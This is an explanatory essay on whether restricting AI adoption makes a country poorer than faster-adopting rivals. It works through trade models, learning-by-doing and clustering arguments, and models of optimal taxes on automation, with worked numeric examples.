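# Why policy that slows AI adoption can leave a country poorer than its faster-adopting rivals

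## The argument and what "poorer" means

Countries grow rich mainly by putting better techniques to work, and economists have long warned that a country can fall behind by keeping them out. Since 2025, some economists, officials and company founders have applied that warning to artificial intelligence (AI), claiming that a government that slows the use of AI at home while other countries continue to adopt it will leave its people poorer. This claim is ambiguous because "poorer" can mean poorer than people in those other countries, poorer than they could otherwise have been, or poorer than before, and evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

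In this debate, adoption means that firms and workers use a technology in production. A hospital that buys a foreign system for reading X-rays has adopted AI without inventing anything. Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time, within countries and between them. A restriction is any policy that slows adoption. Incumbents are the firms, workers or professions that earn their living from the older technique, so they have the most reason to ask for a restriction.

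### The chain of reasoning

The argument has five steps. AI raises output per worker. A restriction delays its use at home. Costs fall in rival countries that have no such restriction. Production, investment and new industries then move to those rivals. Finally, the gap compounds each year.

Suppose two countries export bookkeeping, and an hour's work costs a client 50 euros in each. Accountants in the first country start using AI and finish the same work in 45 minutes. If wages stay the same, and leaving aside the price of the software, the job now costs 37.50 euros. Accountants in the second country are not allowed to use AI, so they must accept lower pay or lose clients. These numbers are invented, but a third more output per hour is within the range of 14% to 55% that Yıldırım (2026), in *AI and Trade*, takes from experiments on tasks suited to AI.

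Yıldırım, an economist at Harvard's Growth Lab, gives the fullest version of this argument, using Europe as the case. He also includes the main force that works against it, which is cheaper imports. When foreigners become more productive, their goods get cheaper, and everyone who buys those goods gains, including people and businesses in countries that have not adopted AI. Yıldırım calls this import channel "largely passive". A country gains through the competitiveness channel only if it matches or outpaces its rivals' adoption in the industries that AI affects. He concludes that Europe "cannot free-ride its way to growth", a judgement about the relative size of the two channels that depends on his model.

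The second step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Many things besides policy slow adoption, including poor skills, small firms and expensive electricity. Yıldırım says Europe's slower adoption "partly reflects" deliberate choices about safety, privacy and regulation, but he does not estimate how much. If policy's share is small, lifting the restrictions would recover little of the loss.

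### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

The boldest statement comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, they assert that "any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind", but they do not estimate how far or how quickly. The claim depends on their expectation that advanced AI will bring very rapid growth. They spend most of the essay defending a different thesis, that full automation will arrive whatever anyone decides, and end by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs at the company.

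Drago emphasizes that invitation in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that a firm short of talent benefits when engineers believe its project is inevitable. He also has a stake, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people rather than replace them. He disputes the inevitability, but he wants societies to develop and use a different kind of AI and does not argue that they can do without it. His objection therefore leaves the claim about non-adopters mostly unchallenged.

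The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, puts the point more cautiously. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from historians' name for the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI will cause a second such split but does not answer the question. It concludes only that AI has the "potential to significantly increase the GDP of countries that embrace it", and the forecasts it collects for AI's effect on output range from about 1% to more than 45%. It does not estimate what a country that held back would lose.

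The Council is also an interested party. The last main section of its report, titled "The Trump Revolution", sets out the administration's programme of deregulation and technology exports. The Council calls it "not surprising" that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown faster than the G7 average. But the members range from Japan, which makes chip equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres, and membership doesn't measure how much AI a country's firms use. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the Council's case almost word for word, so the two count as one source.

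In Europe the argument has come from people who want the European Union (EU) to reform. Lagarde (2025), president of the European Central Bank, said in *The transformative power of AI* that Europe was still suffering from its slow adoption of the previous generation of digital technologies. A week later her predecessor, Draghi (2025), went further in *Perchè l'Europa deve investire sull'AI*, telling students in Milan that the gap between countries that embrace innovation and those that hesitate would widen markedly and fast. He blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that when a technology's risks are uncertain the safest course is to slow or limit it. Draghi wrote the EU's best-known reform plan, and the warning supports it. But he also called it irresponsible to let new technologies spread unchecked, as happened with social media, and he conceded that scrapping every rule that has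 held back innovation would not by itself close Europe's gap.

Warnings to poorer countries resemble this argument but differ in the obstacles they describe. The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) also invokes the nineteenth century, but the obstacles it describes are missing capacities. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific remain offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* also warns that delay could leave low- and middle-income countries further behind and shrink the export industries through which many of them hoped to grow. It warns against investing too early and in the wrong things as well.

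The Bank's warnings have since become more urgent. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), an August press release, its chief economist Indermit Gill said that developing countries "must hurry". In Fitzgerald's *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026), Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the Bank's latest flagship report, described "a risk that they will fall behind" without the right policies, by which he meant policies that build up electricity supply, connectivity, skills and institutions. Both organisations finance or advise on such programmes, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. Their warnings concern the losses from late adoption, whatever its cause, and barely address what happens when a country that could adopt AI decides to slow its adoption.

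### What counts as a restriction

Policies can slow adoption in different ways, and there is no reason to expect their economic costs to be the same. An outright ban removes the option for everyone. Barnett and colleagues cite human cloning as a case where a worldwide halt has held so far, which they attribute to the many decades cloning would need to yield any competitive advantage. Under licensing, only approved users can legally use the technology, as when Catholic monarchies licensed printing presses in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Licensing may cost the economy almost nothing if approval is easy to get, but it can come close to a ban if incumbents control it.

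Job protection reduces what a firm gains from adopting AI, because the firm may buy the technology but may not make all the staffing decisions that would save it money. The World Bank cites the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which bars companies from dismissing delivery riders and other platform workers because an algorithm decided so. The directive doesn't restrict most uses of the software.

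Barriers on equipment raise the price of machines or stop their supply. A country can do this to itself with a tariff or to a rival with export controls. The United States restricted exports of AI chips and key equipment to China in October 2022 and, as the Council of Economic Advisers notes, tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. Britain similarly banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers defeated the ban. A government that restricts its own exports to slow a rival's adoption evidently sees some benefit in the delay, though its reasons may be as much military as economic.

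Privacy and safety duties are the hardest to classify as slowing or speeding adoption. They let a firm use AI provided that it tests the system, documents it or obtains consent for the data. Compliance costs money and burdens small firms most. Draghi cites research that found the EU's 2016 data-protection law cut the profits of small European technology companies by about 12%. But people also avoid tools they distrust, so a duty that makes a product safer can speed its adoption. The World Bank points to California and China as leaders in both innovation and regulation, which suggests that such rules don't always drive the industry away.

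Restrictions on using AI also differ from restrictions on developing new AI models. The five-step chain concerns use. A country with no AI laboratory of its own can still equip its accountants with AI tools, and Lagarde says Europe's goal should be to deploy AI across the economy rather than to surpass the leading models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, advising most developing countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local needs before they consider building frontier models. Draghi's Milan speech blurs the distinction by drawing a conclusion about adoption from a count of large models (40 from the United States in the previous year, 15 from China, three from the EU).

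Developing AI also affects national income, because the owners of a technology collect the profits from it. According to the World Bank's 2025 report, those who produce and own AI capture most of the gains. If so, a country might adopt AI freely and still send much of the benefit abroad. Loosening the rules on AI use would not solve this separate problem.

### Three meanings of "poorer"

Suppose that a country's average income stands at 100 today. Its rivals adopt AI and it does not.

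In the mildest case, a relative loss, the country's income rises to 110 while its rivals' rises to 116. Yıldırım's main result is a relative loss, a fall in the EU's share of world income when Europe lags. The Council of Economic Advisers illustrates "the decline of Europe" with another, the fall in the EU's share of world output from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Europeans became much richer over that period, and the Council attributes part of the fall to rapid growth in emerging markets. A relative loss doesn't mean that anyone can buy less than before, but it can still hurt a country by weakening its position in defence and making it harder to keep engineers who could earn more abroad.

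A forgone gain is the difference between the 110 the country reached and what it would have reached had it adopted AI. That second number might be 116, or 112 if the country's industries have less use for AI than its rivals' do. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to infer it from a model or from a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects one group but not a comparable one.

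An absolute loss means that income ends up below 100, lower than before the rivals adopted. Many people take "poorer" to mean this, but it takes much more to bring about. The usual mechanism is a fall in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If the world price of bookkeeping drops by a quarter, a country that depends on selling it must export a third more to pay for the same imported oil. Any imports that have become cheaper help offset this loss. Draghi, who warns of stagnation, calculated that if EU productivity kept growing at its average pace of the past decade, the economy would be about the same size in 25 years as it is now, because the population is shrinking. Total output matters for public debt, as he says, but the same output shared among fewer people means more income per person, so his warning is not a prediction of absolute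 loss.

The choice of measure causes similar confusion. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when a country gets more from the same workers and machines. Real income per person is what the average person can buy, which depends on domestic output and on import and export prices. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD study by Francesco Filippucci, Yıldırım and others, uses this last measure, which comes closest to what "poorer" ordinarily means. The measures can diverge. Draghi reported in *Mario Draghi's speech in Aachen* that the gap in hourly productivity between Europe and the United States had widened by nine percentage points since 2019, but added that this does not in itself measure differences in living standards.

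An average also doesn't show who gets the money. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett, now of Mechanize, guessed there was a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett nevertheless expects AI to create great wealth. If both happened, the adopting country would be richer on national measures, but a worker there with no savings or public support could be destitute.

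### How a small gap compounds

The last step of the chain, from slower growth to lower relative income, is arithmetic. Two countries start with an income of 100, and one grows at 1% a year while the other grows at 1.5%. After *t* years the slower country's income, as a share of the faster one's, is (1.01 ÷ 1.015) to the power *t*. After ten years the incomes are 110.5 and 116.1, and the slower country is about 5% behind. After 30 years they are 134.8 and 156.3, and it is about 14% behind. It would take roughly 140 years to fall to half its rival's income. The slower country gets richer every year, but it suffers a relative loss and, if it could have had the faster rate, a forgone gain of the same size.

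Half a point is a modest assumption for this debate. Lagarde said AI might add 0.8 points a year to European productivity growth if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in the 1920s. Draghi gave the same two figures in Milan. The table shows how far behind a country would fall if it grew at 1% and missed the entire boost while its rival got all of it.

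| Difference in annual growth | Behind after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.8% | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| 0.8 points | 7.6% | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| 1.3 points | 12.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% |

In a similar calculation, the Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the administration's deregulation programme would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, making the economy 6% to 17% larger by 2045 than it would otherwise be. That estimate covers deregulation across the whole economy, so it doesn't measure the cost of restricting AI.

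All these figures assume that the difference in growth lasts, and the right-hand columns depend heavily on that assumption. If the slower country instead lifts its restriction after ten years and then also grows at 1.5%, it stays 4.8% behind, but the gap stops widening. If it can buy the tools its rivals have spent a decade perfecting and jump straight to their level, the gap closes. The delay then costs only the income missed along the way, which totals about 30% of one year's starting income.

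Draghi ruled out the jump in his Aachen speech. He argued that AI improves with use, so the economies that combine the needed investment, energy and data first "will move ahead permanently". The World Bank's figures on diffusion give some reason to doubt this. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This suggests that a latecomer to AI could get the tools more easily than latecomers to steam did, although quick access to a chatbot is not the same as a reorganised economy.

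## Trade models: what happens to a country when only its rivals adopt

A country that keeps its old techniques while its rivals adopt better ones may get richer, get poorer or stay where it was, depending mostly on what it sells and buys. Economists work this out with comparative advantage, the principle that a country gains by exporting whatever it gives up least to make, even if another country makes everything more efficiently. If Home must give up two sets of accounts to build one machine, and Foreign only half a set, Foreign should build the machines and Home should do the accounts.

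### Two countries and two goods

Suppose Home and Foreign have 100 workers each, who produce and consume bookkeeping (Y) and machines (X). A Home worker can make 2 Y or 1 X, and a Foreign worker can make 1 Y or 2 X. Everyone spends half their income on each good. Labour is the only input, shipping costs nothing, and wages adjust until everyone has a job. Welfare is the square root of the product of the two quantities consumed, so it rises by 1% when people get 1% more of both goods.

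Without trade, Home puts 50 workers on each good and produces 100 units of Y and 50 of X. Its welfare is √(100 × 50), or about 71. Foreign produces 50 units of Y and 100 of X, so its welfare is also about 71.

With trade, Home makes only Y and Foreign makes only X, 200 units each. The world spends the same amount on both goods, so one Y trades for one X. Each country keeps half its output and trades the other half, so it consumes 100 units of each good. Welfare is 100 in both countries, though productivity hasn't changed in either.

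In case A, Foreign adopts a technique that doubles its output of X, its own export, to 4 per worker. The world now has 400 X and still only 200 Y, so one Y buys two X. Home sells 100 Y, receives 200 X and reaches √(100 × 200), or 141. Foreign reaches 141 too. Home has gained as much as Foreign without adopting the technique, and banning it would not make Home poorer. Even if the technique let a Home worker make 2 X instead of 1, that worker would do better to make 2 Y and trade them for 4 X.

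In case B, Foreign can still make 2 X per worker, but a new technique lets it make 4 Y per worker, and Y is Home's export. Foreign now gives up half an X to make each Y, just as Home does, so neither country gains by trading. Home goes back to making 100 Y and 50 X, and its welfare drops to 71. Foreign makes 200 Y and 100 X, and its welfare reaches 141. Home's workers are as skilled as before and all of them have jobs, but each Y is now worth half an X instead of one.

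In case C, Home adopts the new bookkeeping technique too, so its workers also make 4 Y each. Home produces 400 Y, Foreign produces 200 X, and one Y trades for half an X. Home keeps 200 Y and swaps the rest for 100 X, which brings it to 141. Foreign stays at 141, so Home's adoption does not make Foreign worse off.

| Case | A Home worker makes | A Foreign worker makes | Home consumes | Home's welfare | Foreign's welfare |
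|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2 Y or 1 X | 1 Y or 2 X | 100 Y, 50 X | 71 | 71 |
| Trade, old techniques | 2 Y or 1 X | 1 Y or 2 X | 100 Y, 100 X | 100 | 100 |
| A: Foreign improves its own export | 2 Y or 1 X | 1 Y or 4 X | 100 Y, 200 X | 141 | 141 |
| B: Foreign improves Home's export | 2 Y or 1 X | 4 Y or 2 X | 100 Y, 50 X | 71 | 141 |
| C: Home adopts too | 4 Y or 1 X | 4 Y or 2 X | 200 Y, 100 X | 141 | 141 |

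The harm to Home thus depends on which industry Foreign improves. When Foreign improves bookkeeping, Home suffers all three kinds of loss. Its income is half of Foreign's, half of what it could have been, and 29% lower than before.

Foreign's adoption causes only part of this. If Home alone had adopted the new bookkeeping technique, it would have reached 141. Refusing the technique therefore leaves Home 41 points lower even if Foreign doesn't use it either. Foreign's adoption lowers Home by another 29 points.

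In this model, Home can lose at most those 29 points compared with where it started. It can always stop trading and make both goods itself, so a rival can at worst wipe out its gains from trade. This limit applies only to absolute loss, and the forgone gain in case B is much larger, at 71 points.

Home does not always lose more as Foreign becomes more productive. If Foreign's workers could make only 2 Y each, Home would lose nothing, because Foreign would do at least as well by sticking to machines. At 3 Y, Home falls to 82, and at 4 Y it reaches its lowest point. Beyond that, bookkeeping becomes so cheap that Home does better to build machines and import its bookkeeping, and at 8 Y Home is back at 100. But this recovery assumes that Home's bookkeepers can switch to building machines immediately.

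### Samuelson's warning

The economist Paul Samuelson made the case B argument in a dispute about outsourcing. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) rejected as "dead wrong" his colleagues' public assurances that a rich country as a whole must gain from trade as poorer countries improve. In his example, America has 100 workers and China has 1,000, who are on average a tenth as productive. Trade doubles income per person in both countries. If China then becomes four times as productive in the good it already exports, incomes double again in both. If China instead becomes sixteen times as productive in the good America exports, trade ends and American income per person halves.

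Samuelson admitted that this was overdramatic, so an appendix adds a third good, which both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good alone, and the United States stops making it and imports it instead. Trade in the third good grows, but American income per person still falls by 20.6%.

Samuelson did not conclude that America should protect itself, and warned that tariffs often do more harm than the competition they are meant to stop. He described competition from imitators as a "head wind" that had slowed the leader's growth, but he didn't think American incomes had fallen. A country that restricts AI can remedy case B by adopting AI, whereas America in his story had no better technique to adopt.

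Adoption can also hurt the adopter. If people buy little more of a good when it gets cheaper, a large rise in output can push its price down so far that the producing country ends up poorer. In Samuelson's example, China quadruples its output and its share of world income drops from a half to a fifth.

*Technology and Trade*, a survey by Grossman and Helpman (1994), traces the distinction between improving one's own exports and improving a rival's back at least to the British economist John Hicks in 1953. It also describes a model in which one country trails best practice by a few years and the other by many, and the advanced country exports the goods whose techniques improve fastest. When the advanced country shortens its lag further, its costs fall most in goods it already exports. The trailing country's imports get cheaper, so it becomes richer even as the technological gap widens. If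 the trailing country catches up instead, the advanced country may lose.

That should only partly reassure Europe. Yıldırım expects AI to raise productivity most in information services, finance and professional services, and he counts finance, professional services and advanced manufacturing among the industries behind Europe's recent growth. Europe therefore gains as a buyer of American software but may lose as a seller of insurance or engineering advice. The OECD has tried to add up such gains and losses in a many-country simulation.

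### Countries do not compete as firms do

Ten years before Samuelson's article, Krugman (1994) argued in *Competitiveness* that such losses were possible but tiny in practice. He objected to treating the United States and Japan as rivals like Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Pepsi's workers buy hardly any Coke, so one company's success tends to come at the other's expense. Countries, however, buy from and supply each other, and they sell most of what they make at home. US exports were then about 10% of the value the economy produced, whereas General Motors sold virtually everything to people who didn't work there.

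Krugman accepted that a country could lose through its terms of trade, as Home does in case B, and checked whether the United States had. He compared growth in output per hour worked with growth in purchasing power per hour worked, which values exports by the imports they can buy. From 1959 to 1973 the two grew almost equally, at 1.85% and 1.87% a year. From 1973 to 1990, when Japanese firms were moving into American car and electronics markets, output grew by 0.73% a year and purchasing power by 0.65%. The difference adds up to about 1.4% over the 17 years, and part of it must reflect higher oil prices. He reported similar results for Japan and the European Community.

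This is good evidence that large economies have lost little to foreign competitors, but much weaker evidence about a small country that depends on one or two exports. It also doesn't justify restricting AI, because Krugman found that a country's living standards grow at the rate of its own productivity. A country that holds back its productivity will therefore be poorer than it could have been, whatever its rivals do. In the example of Home and Foreign, his evidence suggests that Home would lose fewer than 29 points to its rival, but it doesn't reduce the 41 points Home loses by refusing the technique.

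Krugman has since applied case A to American technology in *Europe v America* (2026). Two countries again have 100 workers each. Half of America's workers make all the world's tech, and both countries are equally good at making everything else. When productivity in tech doubles, the price of tech halves. Measured at the old prices, American output rises by 50% and European output doesn't change, but living standards in the two countries remain equal. If people spend a quarter of their income on tech, wages in both countries buy about 19% more.

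This result holds only if competition pushes prices down, as Krugman says in *Europe's Tech Lag*. *European stagnation is real*, a reply to Krugman in the newsletter Silicon Continent, doubts that competition is strong enough, since Apple's margins are around 40% and the AI company Anthropic earns about 70% on running its models. When margins are this high, much of the gain goes to shareholders, and American households and institutions own around 60% of American shares. The objection is strong, but it concerns the separate question of who owns the technology.

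Silicon Continent also argues that software firms bid up the pay of American hairdressers, whose services nobody can import, while German hairdressers get no such raise. In Krugman's model, this doesn't follow as long as both countries still build cars equally well, because American software firms can hire car workers at a wage that the world price of cars limits. The argument works once America has stopped making most of the traded goods that Europe makes.

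### When experience makes the difference

In all these examples, a country catches up as soon as it lifts its restriction, so Home moves from case B to case C the day it legalises the new technique. Learning by doing, in which producers get better at making something the more they make it, can prevent this immediate catch-up.

Krugman (1987) built the standard model in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, and Grossman and Helpman describe it in their survey. In the model, two countries can make a wide range of goods, and a country's productivity in each industry rises with the amount it has produced so far. Firms learn only from other firms in their own country. The country that starts out making a good gets better at it while the other learns nothing, so its lead grows every year. An early accident or policy can therefore permanently determine which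 country makes which goods.

The bookkeeping example shows how a temporary ban can do this. Suppose the new technique improves with use, and Foreign's workers go from making 4 Y each to 8 Y while Home bans it. When Home lifts the ban, its inexperienced workers can make only 4 Y each. At Foreign's prices one machine buys 4 Y, so a Home worker can get as much bookkeeping by building a machine and selling it. Home's firms therefore have no reason to start using the technique, and they never gain the experience. Home's welfare is 100, the same as at the start. It would have reached 200 if Home had adopted the technique when Foreign did.

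Krugman drew the opposite policy lesson from the same mechanism. A government could subsidise an industry briefly while its firms gained experience, then withdraw the money, and the country would keep the industry permanently. But winning an industry may still leave a country worse off. Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between American and Japanese makers of an early memory chip from 1978 to 1983. They found that Japan's firms would have been uncompetitive without a protected home market, but that the protection cost Japan more than it gained.

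The lasting loss disappears if firms can learn from experience abroad. If Home's beginners could start at 8 Y, Home would reach 200 as soon as the ban ended. Grossman and Helpman show that when all learning crosses borders, past production gives neither country an advantage. Chips are a demanding test because chip making is a textbook case of learning by doing. Grossman and Helpman cite Irwin and Klenow, who found that chip makers learn as much from foreign firms as from other firms in their own country. *Industrial Policy in Chips* (Goldberg 2025) also estimates large learning spillovers across borders and concludes that latecomers can enter at a low price.

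Some of what early users of AI learn goes into the next version of the software, which a latecomer can buy. But the knowledge of how to reorganise an accounting firm around the software stays largely with the people who did it. Buying the software also requires a willing seller. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* describes an episode in which US government action switched off an American AI model for users at home and abroad, and argues that this made Europe's dependence an operational risk.

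A technological lead can work against a country. Grossman and Helpman describe a model by Brezis and colleagues in which learning about each technique eventually runs out and new techniques arrive from time to time. A new technique has more potential than the old one, but beginners using it are at first less productive than experienced workers using the old one. The leading country has high wages and is good at the old technique, so its firms pass over the new one. In the lagging country, wages are low enough to make the new technique profitable, so its firms adopt it first, and the country overtakes the leader as they gain experience. This could help a country that missed one generation of AI adopt the next, but only if it has lifted its restriction by then and experience with the previous generation gives no advantage with the new one.

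### Why new industries settle where others already are

A country that delays can also miss out on industries that do not exist yet. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, Krugman (1991) explained how two similar regions can split into an industrial core and an agricultural periphery. Large factories have lower costs per unit, so a firm prefers to build one and ship from it. To save on transport, it builds where most customers are. Its workers are customers too, so each new factory makes the place more attractive to the next firm. A small early lead can decide where the core forms.

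A restriction on using AI can cause such a lag because a start-up that sells AI accounting software, for example, needs accountants who can legally buy it. If the start-up opens abroad instead, programmers and specialised suppliers gather there, and later start-ups have good reason to follow even after the restriction ends. Silicon Continent argues that Europe is already losing the next round of technology industries this way.

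Baldwin, Martin and Ottaviano (1998) connect clustering to the nineteenth-century divergence that the Council of Economic Advisers invokes. In their model, industry is spread out and growth is slow while trade is expensive. As trade costs fall, one region industrialises rapidly and incomes diverge. Easier trade can therefore make a non-adopter's imports cheaper but also lead its industry to move abroad.

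The pull is weaker between countries than within one. MIT's lecture notes *Economic Geography (II)* (2013) describe Krugman's 1991 model as one of his earlier trade models with the added assumption that workers move freely. Germans rarely move to California, so much of Germany's demand stays in Germany. Many businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and schools, must also stay near the people they serve, so an AI ban would make them less efficient but wouldn't make them leave.

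Many rich places also lack a technology cluster. Krugman (2025), in *Tech and the Wealth of Nations*, notes that the United States has no big technology clusters outside the San Francisco Bay area and, to a lesser extent, Seattle. Productivity gaps between American regions are about as wide as the gap between America and Europe, yet few people regard the rest of the country as a failure. The comparison makes Europe's position look somewhat better than it is, since a Texan can take a job in San Francisco without a visa and benefits from federal taxes paid there. Krugman gives "a definite maybe" as his answer to whether Silicon Valley's benefits reach other countries.

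### Capital and people who leave

So far Home has kept its 100 workers regardless of their pay. But in case B a Foreign worker earns twice as much as a Home worker, which gives Home workers a strong reason to emigrate. Investors have a similar reason to build where the new technique is legal.

When workers leave Home, those who stay become poorer if the leavers had made others more productive, as an engineer who keeps a factory running does, or if their taxes had paid for schools. Without such effects, the 90 workers remaining in case B of the simple model would each consume as much as when there were 100. If departures instead cut each remaining worker's output by a fifth in both industries, Home's welfare per 100 workers falls from 71 to 57. The loss can then exceed the gains from trade, because Home has become worse at producing for itself.

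Samuelson's model leaves out movements of capital, although he acknowledged that they were central and his account of American wages depends on them. He argued that even janitors in the United States once earned high pay because American workers had something close to a monopoly on the country's capital and know-how. After the Second World War, both spread abroad faster, and workers in Western Europe and then the Pacific Rim began to compete with lower-paid Americans, much as immigrants would have done. If restrictions on AI drove capital out of a country, wages there could come under the same pressure, and the people least able to move would bear most of it.

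Workers who move between countries can also shorten a delay. Engineers who had trained and worked in the United States returned home and helped build the chip industries of South Korea and Taiwan. Foreign firms can bring experience too. Goldberg (2024) reported that the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, was on track to meet its production targets for 2025. Many observers had expected TSMC to fail in Arizona because they thought its skills came from long practice in Taiwan. A country that ends a restriction can hope for similar investment if it still has customers and workers whom foreign firms want.

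## Models in which slower adoption leaves people better off

The trade examples assumed that every worker in a country had the same income and found a new job immediately after losing the old one. Actual automation raises some people's pay and cuts other people's, often for years. Several economists have built models that include these effects, in which a government can make its people better off by slowing automation, even though the country produces less for a time. These models rely on the difference between national income, which is the total of everyone's income, and welfare, which also depends on who gets the money and when.

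Suppose ten workers earn €100 each. Automation raises nine of their incomes to €104 but takes over the tenth worker's job, and that worker's income falls to €70. National income rises from €1,000 to €1,006. But economists usually assume that an extra euro matters less to people who already have more. If welfare is the sum of the logarithms of incomes, a common way to write that assumption, the tenth worker's loss slightly outweighs the other nine's gains, so total welfare falls.

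A ban would restore everyone to 100, but if each of the nine winners instead gave the tenth worker 3.40, all ten would have 100.60. An economist who wants to justify slowing adoption therefore has to explain why such payments won't happen or identify a harm that money cannot undo.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that displaced workers take time to find new work and cannot borrow against their future pay. Their income drops when their occupation is automated and partly recovers as they move to other jobs, so they need money most in the first few years. When deciding whether to automate, firms weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who aren't short of cash. They have no reason to account for displaced workers' early need for money, so they automate too fast. A government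 would want to slow them even if it had no wish to redistribute income.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to the United States from 1980, when routine jobs made up 56% of employment. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to nearly 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi had put the gain at 4% in a 2022 working paper, so the size of the gain evidently depends heavily on modelling choices.

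Many governments subsidise investment, and Beraja and Zorzi say they could temporarily cut the subsidy for automation instead of introducing a new tax. South Korea cut its automation tax credit for large firms from 7% to 3% in 2018, according to ITIF's *Industries impacted by quasi robot tax South Korea reduced industrial robot installations* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that opposes robot taxes.

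The model is an awkward guide to AI for two reasons. Beraja and Zorzi note that language-processing AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or machine operators. And automation in their model raises consumption by only 5.3% over the first 40 years, or about 0.13% a year, so slowing it sacrifices little. Lagarde's scenarios for AI added 0.8 or 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. On the other hand, Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing automation when pay gaps opened faster than they had in the American data, so a sudden wave of AI layoffs would strengthen their case. The model also has no foreign trade, so it does not cover trade competition with faster-adopting countries.

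### Workers who cannot retrain

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) find a reason to tax robots, but it differs from the one Bill Gates gave. Gates proposed the tax to replace the revenue that governments lose when routine jobs disappear. They reject that reason because automation in their model increases total tax revenue. Workers in the model choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and can never switch. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so the pay gap between them widens.

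The government wants to support routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what work they do. If it is generous to people on low incomes, a well-paid engineer can cut back to a few hours a week and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between engineers and routine workers, so the engineer would have to work longer to earn a routine worker's income and would gain less by cutting back. The government can then afford to give routine workers more support.

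In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third and zero after that, by which time everyone who chose a routine occupation before 2018 has retired. Younger people can still choose, and the government does better to encourage them into non-routine work than to protect routine wages. The US tax on robots was already an estimated 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform, so the plan would raise it by about three points in the first decade and cut it from the third. If robot prices fell as fast as computer prices once did, the best tax would start at 5.7% and fall almost to zero after ten years.

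The tax raises welfare by 0.21%. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2% of consumption, and older non-routine workers lose about as much. This economy doesn't trade either.

### Deriving the tax from its effect on pay

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, wanted a tax rate that did not depend on a detailed theory of how robots and workers combine. They start from what happens when a country adds one more robot. Pay gaps widen. Suppose the government then adjusts income tax so that nobody ends up better or worse off. High earners can now match a low earner's income in fewer hours, and the tax schedule that deters them from doing so leads people to work slightly less. The government loses income tax on that work. Whoever bought the robot does not bear this loss, so the right robot tax is the revenue lost per dollar spent on robots. At each point in the pay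 distribution, that loss is the product of four quantities, which Costinot and Werning then add up:

*marginal income tax rate × earnings per dollar spent on robots × response of working hours × widening of pay gaps*

Economists can estimate all four without deciding how much a government should care about the poor, since nobody's welfare has changed. For the last one, Costinot and Werning use a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. In their April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning calculate a robot tax of between 3.8% and 6.4%. The published range is 1% to 3.7%, as Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* for MIT's news office. The same method gives a tax on imports of at most 0.11%.

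The tax has no end date, but in a simplified version of the model it falls as robots improve, because each additional robot then does less to widen pay gaps. In the paper's numerical example, a government that can also reform income tax gains many times more than one that can only tax machines. In an earlier abstract, Costinot and Werning write that technological progress is "always welcome" even when governments have limited tax tools. The theory includes trade but assumes that the country cannot influence world prices, and it leaves out rival governments that might attract the robots by taxing them less.

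### Automation that saves little

Acemoglu and Restrepo coined the term "so-so" automation for machines that replace workers without raising productivity much. Suppose a worker costs a firm 20 euros an hour and a machine does the same job for 19. The firm buys the machine to save one euro. If the worker soon finds a job that produces 20 euros an hour, the country gains that euro too. If the next job produces only 17, the country has spent 19 euros on the machine to free up 17 euros of labour, and is two euros poorer. If the machine cost only eight euros, the country would be nine euros richer even with the worker producing 17.

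A country that forgoes so-so automation also loses little in foreign markets, since a rival that adopts the 19-euro machine can undercut the worker by only 5%. By contrast, AI cut costs by a quarter in the bookkeeping example, a difference no exporter could ignore. Port automation may be a real case in which the gains are small.

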